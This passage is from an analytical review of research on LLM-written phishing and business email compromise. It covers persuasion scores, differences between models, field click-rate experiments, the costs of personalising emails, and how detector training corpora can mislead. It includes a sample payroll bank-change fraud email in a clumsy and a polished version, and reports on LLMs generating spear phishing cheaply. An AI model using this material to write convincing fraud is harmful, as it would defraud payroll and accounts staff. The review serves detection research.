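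In human-written text, phishing scored higher than legitimate messages on every pair, with effect sizes from 0.107 to 0.304. The effect size is the chance that a randomly chosen phishing message scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, minus the chance that it scores lower. Ignoring ties, an effect size of 0.304 means the phishing message scores higher about 65% of the time.

In generated text, the difference almost disappeared. Phishing still scored significantly higher on only two pairs, authority with liking and liking with itself. The larger of those effects was 0.039, which means the phishing message scored higher in about 52% of comparisons. Legitimate messages scored slightly higher on twelve pairs, and there was no significant difference on the other seven.

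The reason is that LLMs raised the scores of both kinds of message. Chen and colleagues calculated the rise for fraud, $\delta_{\text{fraud}}$, as the median score of generated fraud minus the median score of human-written fraud. They did the same for legitimate text and subtracted one rise from the other. For liking paired with itself, the result was

$$\kappa = \delta_{\text{fraud}} - \delta_{\text{legitimate}} = 0.699 - 0.807 = -0.108$$

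A negative $\kappa$ means the rise was larger in legitimate text. Suppose, with invented starting points, that the median was 0.20 for human-written fraud and 0.08 for human-written legitimate mail, a gap of 0.12. Adding the measured rises gives 0.899 for generated fraud and 0.887 for generated legitimate mail. Both are far friendlier, and the gap has shrunk to 0.012. Authority paired with reciprocity showed the same pattern with smaller rises, 0.173 in fraud and 0.265 in legitimate text, for a net shift of −0.092.

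The gap shrinks only if honest people use LLMs too. With the same invented starting points, a detector could easily catch generated fraud at 0.899 in an office where everyone still wrote their own email, at 0.08. That advantage would disappear once the staff also used chatbots.

The human-written and generated messages came from different datasets, so the topics may differ as well as the writers, and Chen and colleagues say that their overall comparison can't separate the two. Another of their experiments had better control because it used three procedures to reword the same 1,600 phishing messages. Fairly free rewriting by an LLM raised the scores on several pairs, including authority with liking. The other two procedures, one based mostly on synonym replacement and the other on fixed rules, generally changed the scores less or lowered them. Whether an LLM makes fraud more persuasive in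 style may therefore depend on how freely it rewrites the message, and a light polish may leave the persuasion unchanged.

### Differences between models

The wording also varies with the model. Chen and colleagues gave six LLMs the same prompts and procedure, then counted eight features in the resulting phishing messages. Direct instructions to open a page appeared in 37.1% of the messages from GPT and 83.6% of those from Gemini. Explicit requests to click or open something appeared in 23.0% to 59.5% of messages, depending on the model. The other features, which included urgency and conversational wording, also differed significantly between models.

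Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues found similar variation with their standard template. GPT-4 gave 88% of its emails a credible sender, but Llama 3.3 did so for only 57%, often because it signed emails with pseudonyms such as "ComedyLover". In the emails that Claude 3 Haiku wrote for one person, 61% of the two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 89% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Claude wrote more emails than Gemini, and more text usually means more repetition, but Gemma wrote more than either and 82% of its two-word sequences were distinct.

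Eze and Shamir's profile of generated phishing therefore describes only what one service wrote in response to one set of requests. Some of these differences would matter less in BEC, where the criminal decides whom to impersonate and seldom needs the victim to open a web page. But a criminal can switch models in minutes, and a detector trained on one model's wording may miss emails written by another.

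### One request in two versions

An invented example shows what polishing can and can't remove. A fraudster posing as an employee might write to Dana in payroll:

> Dear Dana, i have change my bank and old acount is close. Kindly update my salary to new acount before friday payroll. Reply me urgent!!

After polishing, the request could read:

> Hi Dana, I've recently changed banks and my old account is now closed. Could you please switch my salary to the new account before Friday's payroll? Just let me know what you need from me.

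| Cue | Clumsy version | Polished version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "acount", twice | correct | vanishes |
| Grammar | "have change", "is close", "Reply me" | correct | vanishes |
| Capitals and punctuation | "i", "friday", "!!" | standard | vanishes |
| Stiff stock phrase | "Kindly" | "Could you please" | vanishes |
| Open pressure | "urgent" | none | vanishes |
| New account | "new acount" | "the new account" | remains |
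| Deadline | "before friday payroll" | "before Friday's payroll" | remains |
| Request to act | "update my salary" | "switch my salary" | remains |

The fraud can't work without the new account and the request, so both have to stay. The deadline is slightly more flexible, because a fraudster could leave out the date and rely on the payroll calendar, but the account change still has to go through before the salary is paid. The polished version no longer contains the word "urgent", although the deadline still puts some pressure on Dana.

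Even the cues that remain may look different to a detector that counts words. If it has learned that "acount" is a sign of fraud, the corrected spelling removes that evidence, and "account" appears in thousands of honest emails. An employee who really had changed banks could send the polished version word for word. From the three remaining cues, Dana can tell that the request needs checking, but not that it is fraudulent.

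Data on real phishing suggest that the story varies more than the request. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.9 million distinct phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026. No single theme accounted for more than 21.3% of them, but 73.0% asked the recipient to visit a web page. The study covers phishing in general and doesn't separate generated emails from human-written ones.

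Requests change over time, for reasons that may have nothing to do with LLMs. Park and colleagues also found in an older archive that the share of invoice phishing emails that asked the victim to get in touch offline, for instance by phone, rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. A detector that had learned to expect a link in a fake invoice would miss many of these emails, regardless of how well the criminal wrote them.

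### Short openers and later messages

Most first messages in BEC are too short for any of these differences to show. "Are you at your desk?" has no spelling mistakes to correct and no room for a pretext. A person or a model could write either that or a variant such as "Are you in the office?"

Verb frequency was the clearest grammatical difference Eze and Shamir found, but it helps little with very short messages. Their rates imply about 8.5 verbs in an 80-word generated phishing email and 3.5 in a Nigerian letter of the same length, a difference that a program could often use. In a five-word message, the same rates imply 0.5 and 0.2 verbs, but the actual message has one verb, whoever wrote it. Their shortest generated email was 280 characters long, so their data don't directly cover a 21-character opener.

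The later messages in a BEC exchange should show more of the difference in wording, because once the target has replied, the fraudster has to supply the account details, explain why the usual form won't do and respond to doubts. There seems to be no published comparison of how people and LLMs write these messages in real BEC cases.

The nearest evidence comes from voice phishing, in which the criminal talks to the victim by phone. Chen and colleagues scored LLM-generated voice phishing dialogues turn by turn. Scores for authority and liking stayed high over the first six malicious turns, at 0.91–0.97 and 0.85–0.90 respectively. The score for reciprocity rose from 0.24 in the first turn to 0.61 in the sixth, as the caller began to offer help, such as a transfer to a supervisor.

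A BEC exchange might develop in a similar way, with a friendly opening followed by offers to make the clerk's job easier. But these dialogues are synthetic, and no real person was deciding whether to send money. Real exchanges are hard to collect because a filter that blocks the first message also prevents the rest of the conversation. The messages most useful for studying an LLM's influence are therefore mainly in the mailboxes of people who replied.

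## Whether recipients fall for generated messages more often

Generated phishing emails deceive people about as often as emails written by a competent person. They do better than generic phishing when the LLM includes details about the recipient, though the best-known figures exaggerate the gain. This evidence all comes from phishing experiments that measured clicks or logins. BEC requires the recipient to reply and then pay, and no participants in these experiments were asked to pay.

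### Personalised emails at a German university

The largest test of personalised emails is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, which Czybik, Kouam and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular phishing training. The university had warned everyone that a test was coming, which probably lowered all click rates.

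Given only an email address, the team's system searched the web for it, had an LLM summarise the information about the person on the first five pages, and had another LLM use the summary to write an email, typically a conference invitation or an offer to collaborate. For comparison, a researcher who specialises in phishing wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each. The other recipients received one of two generic emails.

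| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by LLMs | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by an LLM | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues give the first rate as 10.0% because they divided those clicks by the number of emails sent. By either calculation, the personalised emails got nearly three times as many clicks as the generic ones, and having an LLM write the generic email made no real difference.

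However, the factor of nearly three comes from comparing different groups of people. The team could personalise emails only for the 4,010 employees it had found online, and most of the generic emails went to the other 3,731. Those people may use their email less. About a fifth of the LLM's generic emails to them never arrived, which suggests that a fair number of their accounts were disused.

The team also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen employees who had information online. The next table leaves out everyone else and combines the results for the two generic emails.

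| Public information about the person | Clicked on LLM-personalised email | Clicked on generic email |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |
| Medium | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 6.6% (12 of 181) |
| Much | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |
| All three groups | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) | 5.9% (32 of 547) |

On this fairer comparison, personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8, which is still a clear gain but smaller than the headline figure. The generic emails got only 32 clicks, so the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1.25 to 2.5.

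Oddly, personalisation hardly worked on the people with the most information online. Czybik and colleagues think the LLM paraphrased long profiles more loosely, so the emails included fewer concrete details. But the typical email reused 17% of the profile's words in this group and 18% in the other two, and that difference seems too small to halve the click rate. Another possibility is that people with long public profiles are often senior academics, who get unsolicited conference invitations every week and ignore them.

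### What fluency adds

The two generic emails are the study's only test of fluency without personalisation, but they also differed in topic. The LLM's email invited staff to a survey about internal communication, while the human-written email was a password reset notice much like those in earlier training. This difference could have hidden a modest benefit or harm from better writing.

The experiment also compares an LLM with someone who already writes well, which many criminals don't. In the real spear phishing that Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues examined, only about half the emails read as natural language. An LLM might help the senders of the other half a good deal, but comparing it with a university's own training template can't measure that benefit.

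The hand-personalised emails did far better than the LLM-written ones, although the researcher worked from the same kind of public information and used the same invented senders. So it matters which personal details the writer picks and how they fit the request, not just whether the email includes them. One expert wrote all 100 emails, so the 24.2% figure reflects that person's skill rather than people's in general. The LLMs were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and current models would probably do better.

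The LLMs' advantage was cost. The team spent about $120 to generate 4,010 personalised emails, or just under 3 cents each. At a 10% click rate, that is about 30 cents per click, whereas the researcher spent nearly half an hour per click. The saving matters a lot in mass phishing but less in BEC, where victims who complain to the FBI have lost $123,000 on average and a promising target is easily worth seven minutes of a fraudster's time.

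### Emails from the boss

The experiment closest to BEC used emails that appeared to come from the recipient's supervisor. *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (Galiopoulos, Bethany and colleagues, 2024) analysed 11 months of simulated phishing at a large American public university with about 9,000 employees. Lateral phishing comes from inside an organisation, usually from a compromised account. People wrote the emails for January to October 2023, and GPT-4 wrote those for November.

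| Writer | Apparent sender and story | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Supervisor wants photos for a presentation | 37% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4 | Supervisor wants ideas for a holiday party | 23% | 10.0% |
| Person | Human resources urgently needs contact details | 15% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4 | University announces new dining options | 4% | 0.2% |

Overall, 7.3% of recipients entered data after the human-written emails in October and 6.8% after GPT-4's in November. Galiopoulos and colleagues take this as a sign that the two are about equally effective. But the averages combine emails with different stories, so the similarity may be a coincidence. If GPT-4 had written about an urgent request from human resources and a person had written about the new menu, the result could have been reversed.

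The story in the email clearly mattered more than whether a person or GPT-4 wrote it. The share of recipients who entered data was almost 50 times as high for GPT-4's holiday email as for its dining email. Monthly click rates for the human-written emails also varied widely, from 2.3% in August to 26.6% in October.

Greeting recipients by first name did not make them more likely to enter data. In November, 9.8% of those greeted by first name in a supervisor email did so, compared with 10.2% of those whose email began "Hi Team". Both versions named the right supervisor, but that name came from the university's internal records, not from GPT-4. A fraudster would need an organisation chart or a compromised account to get it.

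The supervisor emails also show that clicks are a poor guide to later steps, since the email with more clicks was the less dangerous one. The human-written request for photos got far more clicks than GPT-4's party email, but only 21% of those who clicked went on to enter data, compared with 44% for the party email.

A revised version of the paper from 2025 makes a fairer comparison. A communications professional and GPT-4 wrote emails from the same prompts, and the university sent them to 9,129 people. Galiopoulos and colleagues conclude that the generated emails were as effective as the professional's, and in some cases more effective. People who had entered data gave as reasons the sender's identity, the message's relevance and its urgency, all of which a competent human writer can also supply.

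### What the filters caught

The abstract of the 2024 version refers to generated emails that the university's existing defences missed. However, the simulated emails did not go through the filters, so their delivery does not show whether the filters would have recognised them.

The university reported that over 60 days its systems detected 18,693 real phishing attempts, and another 934 got through and led to an incident. That is a miss rate of about 5%, or higher if some emails got through without anyone noticing. Nobody sorted these attacks by whether a person or a language model wrote them, so the figure can't show whether generated phishing gets through more often.

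Galiopoulos and colleagues also trained their own detector on 5,000 human-written emails and versions of them reworded by Vicuna, a freely available LLM. It reached 99% precision and recall, but it detects authorship, so these scores don't measure how well it recognises fraud. The best of four existing authorship detectors had found only 68% of the reworded emails before the team retrained it on examples. The team concedes in the revised paper that recognising text from an unknown LLM remains largely unsolved.

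At TU Braunschweig, Czybik and colleagues exempted their server from the spam filter during the experiment, but they also report that without this exemption the university's commercial filters flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails. The team doesn't say how the filters would have treated clumsier emails from the same new domains with the same harmless links. The filters may have missed the emails because there was no bad sender or known malicious address to detect, regardless of who or what wrote the text.

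### Where 54% against 12% comes from

Two smaller American experiments produced much higher click rates. *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models* describes the first, in which Heiding, Schneier and colleagues emailed 112 university students and affiliates a fake Starbucks gift card offer in 2023. The human-written version followed the V-Triad, a set of rules for making phishing emails credible and relevant.

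| Email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Existing phishing email | 19–28% |
| GPT-4 | 30–44% |
| Person following the V-Triad | 69–79% |
| GPT-4 guided by the V-Triad | 43–81% |

The results are ranges because many participants neither clicked nor answered the follow-up questions. The lower figure includes these people, and the upper one leaves them out. The human-written email was much more successful, but it also had a logo and named the recipient's university, which GPT-4's unguided version did not mention.

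The second experiment is the source of the often repeated claim that AI phishing gets 54% of people to click, against 12% for ordinary phishing. In *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities. An AI tool researched each person online, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote the email. These emails had a 54% click rate, the same as emails written by human experts. The rate was 56% when a person could correct the AI-written emails before sending them.

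The control email's 12% is a weak comparison. To make that email, the researchers took text from spam in their own inboxes and toned it down until email programs stopped blocking it. Apart from a reference to a seminar, it had nothing to do with the recipients. The gap of 42 percentage points therefore combines the effects of personalisation, a better story and more effort, and nearly all of it would remain if a person had written the email instead of the LLM. The right comparison is with the experts, and the LLM showed no advantage over them because both reached 54%.

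If anything, the experts achieved more with less personal detail. Their email claimed to be from a researcher at a top university and offered a few places on a project, with a deadline. They tailored it only to where people studied or worked, while the LLM could mention recent projects and collaborators.

Each group had only about 25 people, so 12% means three clicks, and the true rates for the LLM and the experts could differ by more than 20 points in either direction. The absolute rates are also unlikely to apply elsewhere. Participants had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails" in return for a $5 gift card or donation, so they were expecting offers from unfamiliar senders. Even the reused spam got about three times the click rate of the generic emails at TU Braunschweig.

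In 2023 GPT-4 wrote one generic offer for everybody, while in the later study the AI tool researched every recipient. Better models and better information could each explain why LLMs did better in the later study compared with human experts.

### From a click to a payment

Many more people could click on a generated email without any more of them paying. A click takes a second and feels harmless, but a BEC fraudster usually needs somebody to reply, believe the explanation, change an account number or approve an invoice, and perhaps persuade a colleague to countersign.

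Maroni (2026) ran a small experiment that recorded replies for *Artificial Scams*, a master's thesis in Milan. Maroni sent 28 students emails personalised by an automated system and sent 28 others a generic phishing email. Eight people clicked on the personalised emails and one on the generic email. The groups weren't randomly assigned, as the first were volunteers from courses related to cybersecurity and machine learning and the second came from a university mailing list.

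Three people replied to the personalised emails, and nobody replied to the generic one. Two of the replies corrected mistakes, a wrong name and a wrong interest, and the third called the email phishing. None of the three people did what the email asked. A BEC fraudster might welcome the two corrections, because they confirm that somebody reads the mailbox and is willing to talk. But a study that counted all three replies as successes would overstate how many people the emails had deceived.

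The university in the supervisor experiment also logged replies, but Galiopoulos and colleagues don't report them. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) tests generated messages that are closer in content to BEC, with increasing amounts of workplace information. But it asks participants how they judge the messages and what they would do, and people may act differently when a real supplier seems to be waiting for money.

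The field experiments above could overstate or understate how well LLM-written BEC works. They could overstate it because accounts staff often have to follow payment rules that don't apply to a survey invitation. But the experiments also measured responses to a single email, so they missed the later exchange, where an LLM may help a BEC fraudster most.

A company could test this without losing money by sending its payroll clerks simulated requests to change an employee's bank details. People would write some of the requests and an LLM would write the others, all with the same story, and someone would continue the exchange. The company could then compare how many clerks in each group entered the new account before a manager stopped the change.

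## The old fraud archives and synthetic corpora that detectors are trained on

Researchers have almost no genuine BEC to train detectors on. Most published detectors were trained on old archives of phishing, spam and office email, and some newer ones on fraudulent emails that an LLM wrote for the purpose. With either source, a detector can score very well without learning much about BEC. Most of the collections described here cover phishing in general, and only a few target BEC.

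### The public archives

The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) lists the Nazario phishing collection, Enron and SpamAssassin among the most widely used email sources. No standard public dataset exists, so many researchers build their own small collections. The sizes below come from *MeAJOR Corpus* (2025), which merges several sources into one dataset.

| Archive | Emails | Date | Contents |
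|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 517,401 | around 2001 | Office email, used as legitimate mail |
| Nazario | 11,527 | 2004 onwards | Phishing |
| Nigerian Fraud | 3,975 | up to 2007 | Advance-fee letters |
| SpamAssassin | 6,047 | around 2003 | Spam and legitimate mail |
| TREC-07 | 75,419 | 2007 | Spam and legitimate mail |
| CEAS-08 | 39,154 | 2008 | Spam and legitimate mail |

Enron's email is public because American regulators released it while investigating the company. It has no labels, and researchers treat all of it as legitimate. They also use different parts of it, so two detectors "trained on Enron" may have learned from quite different mail. A 2019 survey, *SoK: A Comprehensive Reexamination of Phishing Research*, counted 156,070 emails in the Sent folders alone.

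The Nazario archive is a collection of phishing emails that Jose Nazario picked by hand from his personal inbox and published. *Phishing Codebook* (2024) calls it the best-known phishing dataset, but ended up with only 1,688 emails from 2015 to 2021, which suggests that most of the archive predates 2015.

None of these archives has a label for BEC, and they probably contain very little of it, because a fraudster posing as a supplier writes to accounts payable, not to a private individual. The advance-fee letters are the most similar, since they ask for a reply and then for money, but they promise a stranger a fortune, while BEC imitates a routine payment request.

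### Why real BEC stays private

In June 2021, criminals got into the mailbox of a bookkeeper at Treasure Island, a San Francisco homelessness charity, altered a real supplier's invoice and diverted $625,000. *Business email compromise* (Almutairi, Kang and Alhashimy, 2025), a review of BEC research, suggests that detectors might catch more such fraud if their training data included similar cases. But publishing the emails would expose the charity's correspondence with its supplier. Removing the names, amounts and account details would protect both organisations but also remove much of what a detector needs to learn from.

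Confidentiality agreements and privacy law also make real business email compromise messages hard to obtain. In his doctoral thesis, *An NLP-Driven Framework for Business Email Compromise Detection and Authorship Verification*, Almutairi (2025) describes asking researchers, security companies and business contacts for samples, without success. Many victims also prefer to keep attacks private. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 3% of cyber incidents become public, though this figure is not specific to business email compromise.

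Security companies have real BEC emails. Barracuda built a detector called BEC-Guard using more than 7,000 labelled attacks and access to the email of 1,500 organisations. The collection is private, so outsiders can't check the results or test another detector on the same emails.

Legitimate business email is nearly as hard to get as fraudulent email. For *MaritimEmails*, Bruendler and Clematide had five LLMs write 19,817 email threads between ship brokers and charterers because no real ones were public.

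### What researchers used instead

Many BEC studies have resorted to the public archives. In 2023, Almutairi and two colleagues trained a BEC detector that scored 98.6% on a collection described as 50,199 phishing emails and 25,220 legitimate ones. The total, 75,419, is the size of TREC-07, which *MeAJOR Corpus* lists as spam. The score therefore showed that the detector could recognise bulk mail from 2007. Almutairi and colleagues acknowledge in a later review that such collections may not reflect the style and tactics of BEC.

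Another study in the review combined Enron's mail with features taken from Nigerian letters. The reviewers warn that a detector could learn trivial statistical differences between the two sources instead of signs of deception.

The same problem affects the common pairing of Nazario with Enron. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) describes a dataset with 2,500 emails from each. The phishing dates from 2015 to 2024, so every legitimate email is more than a decade older than every fraudulent one. A detector could take a shortcut and separate them by the names of Enron's traders, or of companies that didn't exist in 2002, even if no LLM wrote any of the emails.

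The old archives have the advantage of variety. The 2019 survey found less than 10% similarity for 91% of the Nazario emails and for more than 97% of those in Enron and SpamAssassin. Synthetic corpora often lack this variety because one model may write thousands of emails from a few instructions.

### PhishFuzzer and its seven versions of each email

Researchers usually build a synthetic corpus from seeds, which are real emails or descriptions of scenarios. An LLM turns each seed into new emails. The researchers then label the results, or carry over the seed's label, and remove or repair the failures. Some frameworks don't need seeds. E-PhishGen, for example, has an LLM invent user profiles and then write both phishing and legitimate mail for them.

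Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2026) built PhishFuzzer, a large recent corpus described in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, from 3,300 real seed emails, which they sorted into phishing, spam and valid mail. Volunteers supplied 300 from personal and company inboxes, 100 of each class. The other 3,000, over 90% of the seeds, came from public archives, and many were old.

The archives often lacked link addresses and attachment names, and the researchers wanted an LLM to fill these in. Before relying on one, they had two experts label 99 emails by what each asked the recipient to do: follow a link, open an attachment, reply, or something unclear. Five LLMs then labelled the same emails five times each. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the experts' label all five times for 98% of the emails, and a small Qwen model did so for 62%.

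A separate check covered the invented links and filenames. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a GPT-5.2 model often left placeholders where an address should have been, so the team chose Gemini for this job too. A detector trained on text with these placeholders could learn to treat square brackets as a sign of fraud.

The last step was to generate six variants of each seed. Three named well-known organisations and three named invented ones, with a short, a medium and a long version in each group. Every variant kept its seed's purpose and label. This produced 19,800 new emails, or 23,100 including the seeds.

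The shortest variants had four to eight sentences, so they did not include one-sentence messages such as "Are you at your desk?", the most common kind of first message in BEC. A detector trained on these variants would have no examples of such messages.

Toth and colleagues used the corpus to test two LLMs, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rather than to train a detector. Each model classified every email twice, first from the subject and body alone, then with the sender, links and attachment names added. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if both precision and recall are high. The last column shows how often a model classified a seed and all six of its variants correctly.

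| Model and input | F1, phishing | F1, spam | All seven versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, text only | 0.893 | 0.387 | 52.9% |
| Qwen, all details | 0.917 | 0.310 | 55.3% |
| Gemini, text only | 0.939 | 0.428 | 60.5% |
| Gemini, all details | 0.958 | 0.383 | 62.9% |

Both models recognised phishing well but classified most of the spam as valid. Whether an email is spam depends partly on what the recipient wants, so this failure is weak evidence of how well the models detect fraud.

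The gain from the extra details is harder to interpret because the team set different domain rules for each class. Phishing variants could use only lookalike or made-up domains, while spam and valid variants could use official ones. A model that treated official domains as a sign of safety would do well on this corpus even if it used no other signal. It would do badly on BEC from a compromised account, where the sender's address is real.

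Qwen was also clearly less accurate on the volunteers' emails than on the public ones. Toth and colleagues suspect that it had seen the public archives during training. This is reasonable, since the archives have been online for years, though the volunteers' emails may also be harder to classify. If they are right, tests on Nazario or Enron will overestimate how well an LLM recognises new fraud.

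The seven versions helped find wrong labels. Given all the details, Gemini classified every version of one email labelled as phishing in the Nazario archive as valid. The team investigated and found that the original was a genuine enquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

### NEST-Phish and its invented company

NEST-Phish is much smaller and more carefully edited. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (Winokur, Treiman and colleagues, 2026) sets all its emails in a fictitious energy company called Nebulon. The corpus started with 40 synthetic emails from an earlier experiment, some of which drew on the older Enron archive.

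The team gave these seeds to ChatGPT 5.2, along with labels for six cues: links, attachments, impersonal greetings, pressure to act quickly, senders from outside the company and requests for personal details. ChatGPT then wrote one pair of emails at a time, one legitimate and one phishing, about the same situation, such as a payroll adjustment. The researchers reviewed each pair before asking for the next, and changed their instructions when the phishing became repetitive or too easy to spot.

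Several team members then classified the emails themselves and marked any that seemed unrealistic, ambiguous or duplicated. A final review cut the set from 169 emails to 146, with 77 legitimate and 69 phishing. The emails removed included, for example, those with contradictory cues or with senders and links that looked plausible for the wrong class. Removing ambiguous emails makes sense for a controlled experiment, but real inboxes contain many of them, so the final set may be easier to classify than real mail.

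Thirty people took a short training course and then judged all the emails. They were right 82.1% of the time but recognised only 74.7% of the phishing emails. The team also trained classifiers on nine tenths of the emails and tested them on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every email had been tested.

| Classifier | Six cues only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 77.4% | 75.3% | 83.0% |
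| Random forest (many decision trees) | 75.4% | 95.9% | 96.5% |

The matched pairs stop a classifier from relying on the topic, but other shortcuts remain. External senders sent 51 of the 69 phishing emails and only 14 of the 77 legitimate ones. A rule that flags every external sender would be right 78.1% of the time, slightly more often than logistic regression with all six cues.

The random forest's 95.9% is suspiciously high for a program that learned from about 131 emails, especially since people got 82.1%. Winokur and colleagues are right that the result demonstrates a learnable signal, but the signal may be quite shallow. The text included the sender's address, and the team had planted clues such as "http" links, lookalike domains and odd file extensions. Decision trees are good at picking up a few telltale strings like these.

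NEST-Phish includes phishing emails on some of the same subjects as BEC. Eight concern finance or supplier billing, and six concern payroll and human resources. People recognised 72.5% of the first group and 75.6% of the second. Fourteen emails are too few to train or test a BEC detector.

### Synthetic corpora made for BEC

In January 2025, *Building a business email compromise research dataset with large language models* introduced the first public BEC dataset, according to its abstract. It describes a system of LLMs that produced a trial set of 20 emails, which a human analyst found credible, and then a set of 279. Holding back a fifth of the larger set for testing would give 56 emails, so each misclassified email would change the measured accuracy by nearly two percentage points.

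Almutairi's thesis used a small number of real BEC incidents to fine-tune an existing LLM. The model then wrote BEC emails, imitations of particular people's style, and frauds impersonating one of those people. Human raters judged whether a sample of 50 was convincing. The dataset also included older phishing, and the best detector reached an F1 of up to 97% on a mixture of real and synthetic mail. Almutairi did not have a large collection of genuine BEC, so it is unknown from this test how the detector would perform on one.

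Some projects use an LLM to score the emails as well as write them. Dasbach-Prisk, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating BEC Emails Generated by LLMs*, scored generated BEC this way as a step towards a training set. LLM scoring is much cheaper than human review, but the model may give high scores to the same features that make generated text recognisable.

Adjei and Ayivor used the largest of these BEC collections, which contains 3,987 fraudulent emails written by GPT-4. This collection is also the clearest example of the main danger of using synthetic data.

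### The authorship shortcut

Suppose a detector is trained on a corpus like Adjei and Ayivor's, in which all the fraud is generated and all the legitimate mail is human-written, and it learns to distinguish LLM from human writing perfectly but learns nothing else. It is then used in an office where LLMs wrote 14% of the BEC, the minimum that Hao and colleagues estimated for April 2025, and 30% of the legitimate mail, a figure invented for this example. The detector flags everything an LLM wrote, so its recall is 14% and its false-positive rate is 30%. The table shows the result for 1,000 frauds and 1,000 legitimate emails.

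| Measure | On the corpus | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 1,000 | 140 |
| Legitimate emails flagged | 0 | 300 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 42% |
| MCC | 1 | −0.19 |

In the office, the detector does worse than flagging emails at random, because an email it flags is less likely to be fraudulent than one it lets through. More LLM use by criminals would raise its recall but wouldn't make it usable, because it would still flag 30% of legitimate email even if LLMs wrote every BEC email.

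A real detector would probably learn a mixture of authorship and fraud, so its results would be less extreme. Adjei and Ayivor's work contains hints of such a mixture. One of their two rankings of CatBoost's features puts average word length and the density of financial keywords at the top. Word length has no obvious connection with fraud, but Eze and Shamir found longer words in generated phishing than in Enron's mail. The subject matter could also explain this, and Adjei and Ayivor's other ranking puts mentions of money and technical threats first.

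Some traces of generation are easier to see. *SecureNet* (2024) reports that phishing emails written by LLMs tended to be short and contain unfilled placeholders, and that nearly all of them were urgent. Its final dataset has only 80 phishing emails and 40 legitimate ones, all checked by hand.

A corpus can avoid the authorship shortcut by including human-written fraud and LLM-written legitimate mail, so that authorship no longer predicts the label. PhishFuzzer does this by including both originals and generated variants of phishing and valid mail. In NEST-Phish, an LLM drafted both classes, so authorship can't separate them either. But a test on NEST-Phish alone can't show whether a detector recognises human-written fraud.

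### Variants on both sides of the split

Corpora with many versions of the same email create another problem. If researchers divided PhishFuzzer at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, each test email would have six close relatives, each with an 80% chance of being in the training set. The probability that at least one of them was there is roughly

$$1 - 0.2^6 = 0.999936$$

Nearly all of the 4,620 test emails would share a seed with an email in the training data, with fewer than one exception on average. A detector could therefore score well by recognising a seed's story and recalling its label. Researchers call this leakage, because information about the test gets into the training.

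Dividing the corpus by seed solves this problem because it keeps all seven versions on the same side of the split. This is possible because PhishFuzzer records each variant's seed. The problem doesn't affect Toth and colleagues' results, because they didn't train either model on the corpus.

Splitting a matched NEST-Phish pair between the training and test data doesn't automatically inflate a detector's score. The two halves have opposite labels, so a detector that memorised the situation from one half would misclassify the other. Keeping pairs together would still be sensible.

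### Whether synthetic fraud is more realistic

Researchers disagree about how much synthetic email resembles what criminals now send. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested LLM agents that decide whether to follow links in email. The agents were tested on 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 legitimate ones, all generated by a Gemini model, with real malicious links in the phishing emails. Litvak argues that synthetic email represents the emerging threat better than the old archives do, because criminals can use the same models and clumsy, hand-written phishing is becoming less typical. Generating emails also lets researchers balance the categories and control the quality of the writing, which they can't do with real phishing.

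Winokur and colleagues warn that generated emails may contain artefacts and recurring patterns from the model even after people edit them. They don't claim that their classifiers' results generalise to real company mail.

Litvak's own corpus shows why that caution is justified. In 98.4% of its legitimate emails, the sender's domain matched the link's domain, so instructions to check for a match worked very well. GPT-4o-mini wrongly blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate emails, and Grok 4.1 Fast only 1.1%. Litvak then generated 100 legitimate emails in which the domains differed, as they do when a colleague shares a document through an outside service. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of these, and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89%.

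As evidence that the legitimate emails are realistic, Litvak reports that 98.7% of them were approved by at least six of the eleven models under at least one of six sets of instructions. This test is easy to pass. Under the most permissive instructions, the models also approved 55% of the phishing emails on average, so many of those would probably have passed too.

Litvak is right that archives from before 2010 are a poor guide to current fraud, but a researcher's synthetic emails may also be a poor guide. A criminal may use a different model from the researcher's, give it a stolen conversation to continue, or rewrite half of the result by hand. Checking how closely synthetic emails resemble real ones would take a large set of recent, genuine BEC emails, and the companies that have one keep it private.

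The argument also applies only to fraud that LLMs write. If their share of BEC is still near the 14% minimum from April 2025, a corpus that contains only generated fraud leaves out most of what criminals send.

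## How detectors built on older fraud perform on newly generated text

Most published detectors do worse on generated phishing than on phishing written by people. How much worse depends heavily on the detector and on the model that generated the text. One study found that old detectors did better on generated emails than on recent real ones. All the figures come from tests on phishing or spam in general, with no separate results for BEC.

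### What a fair test needs

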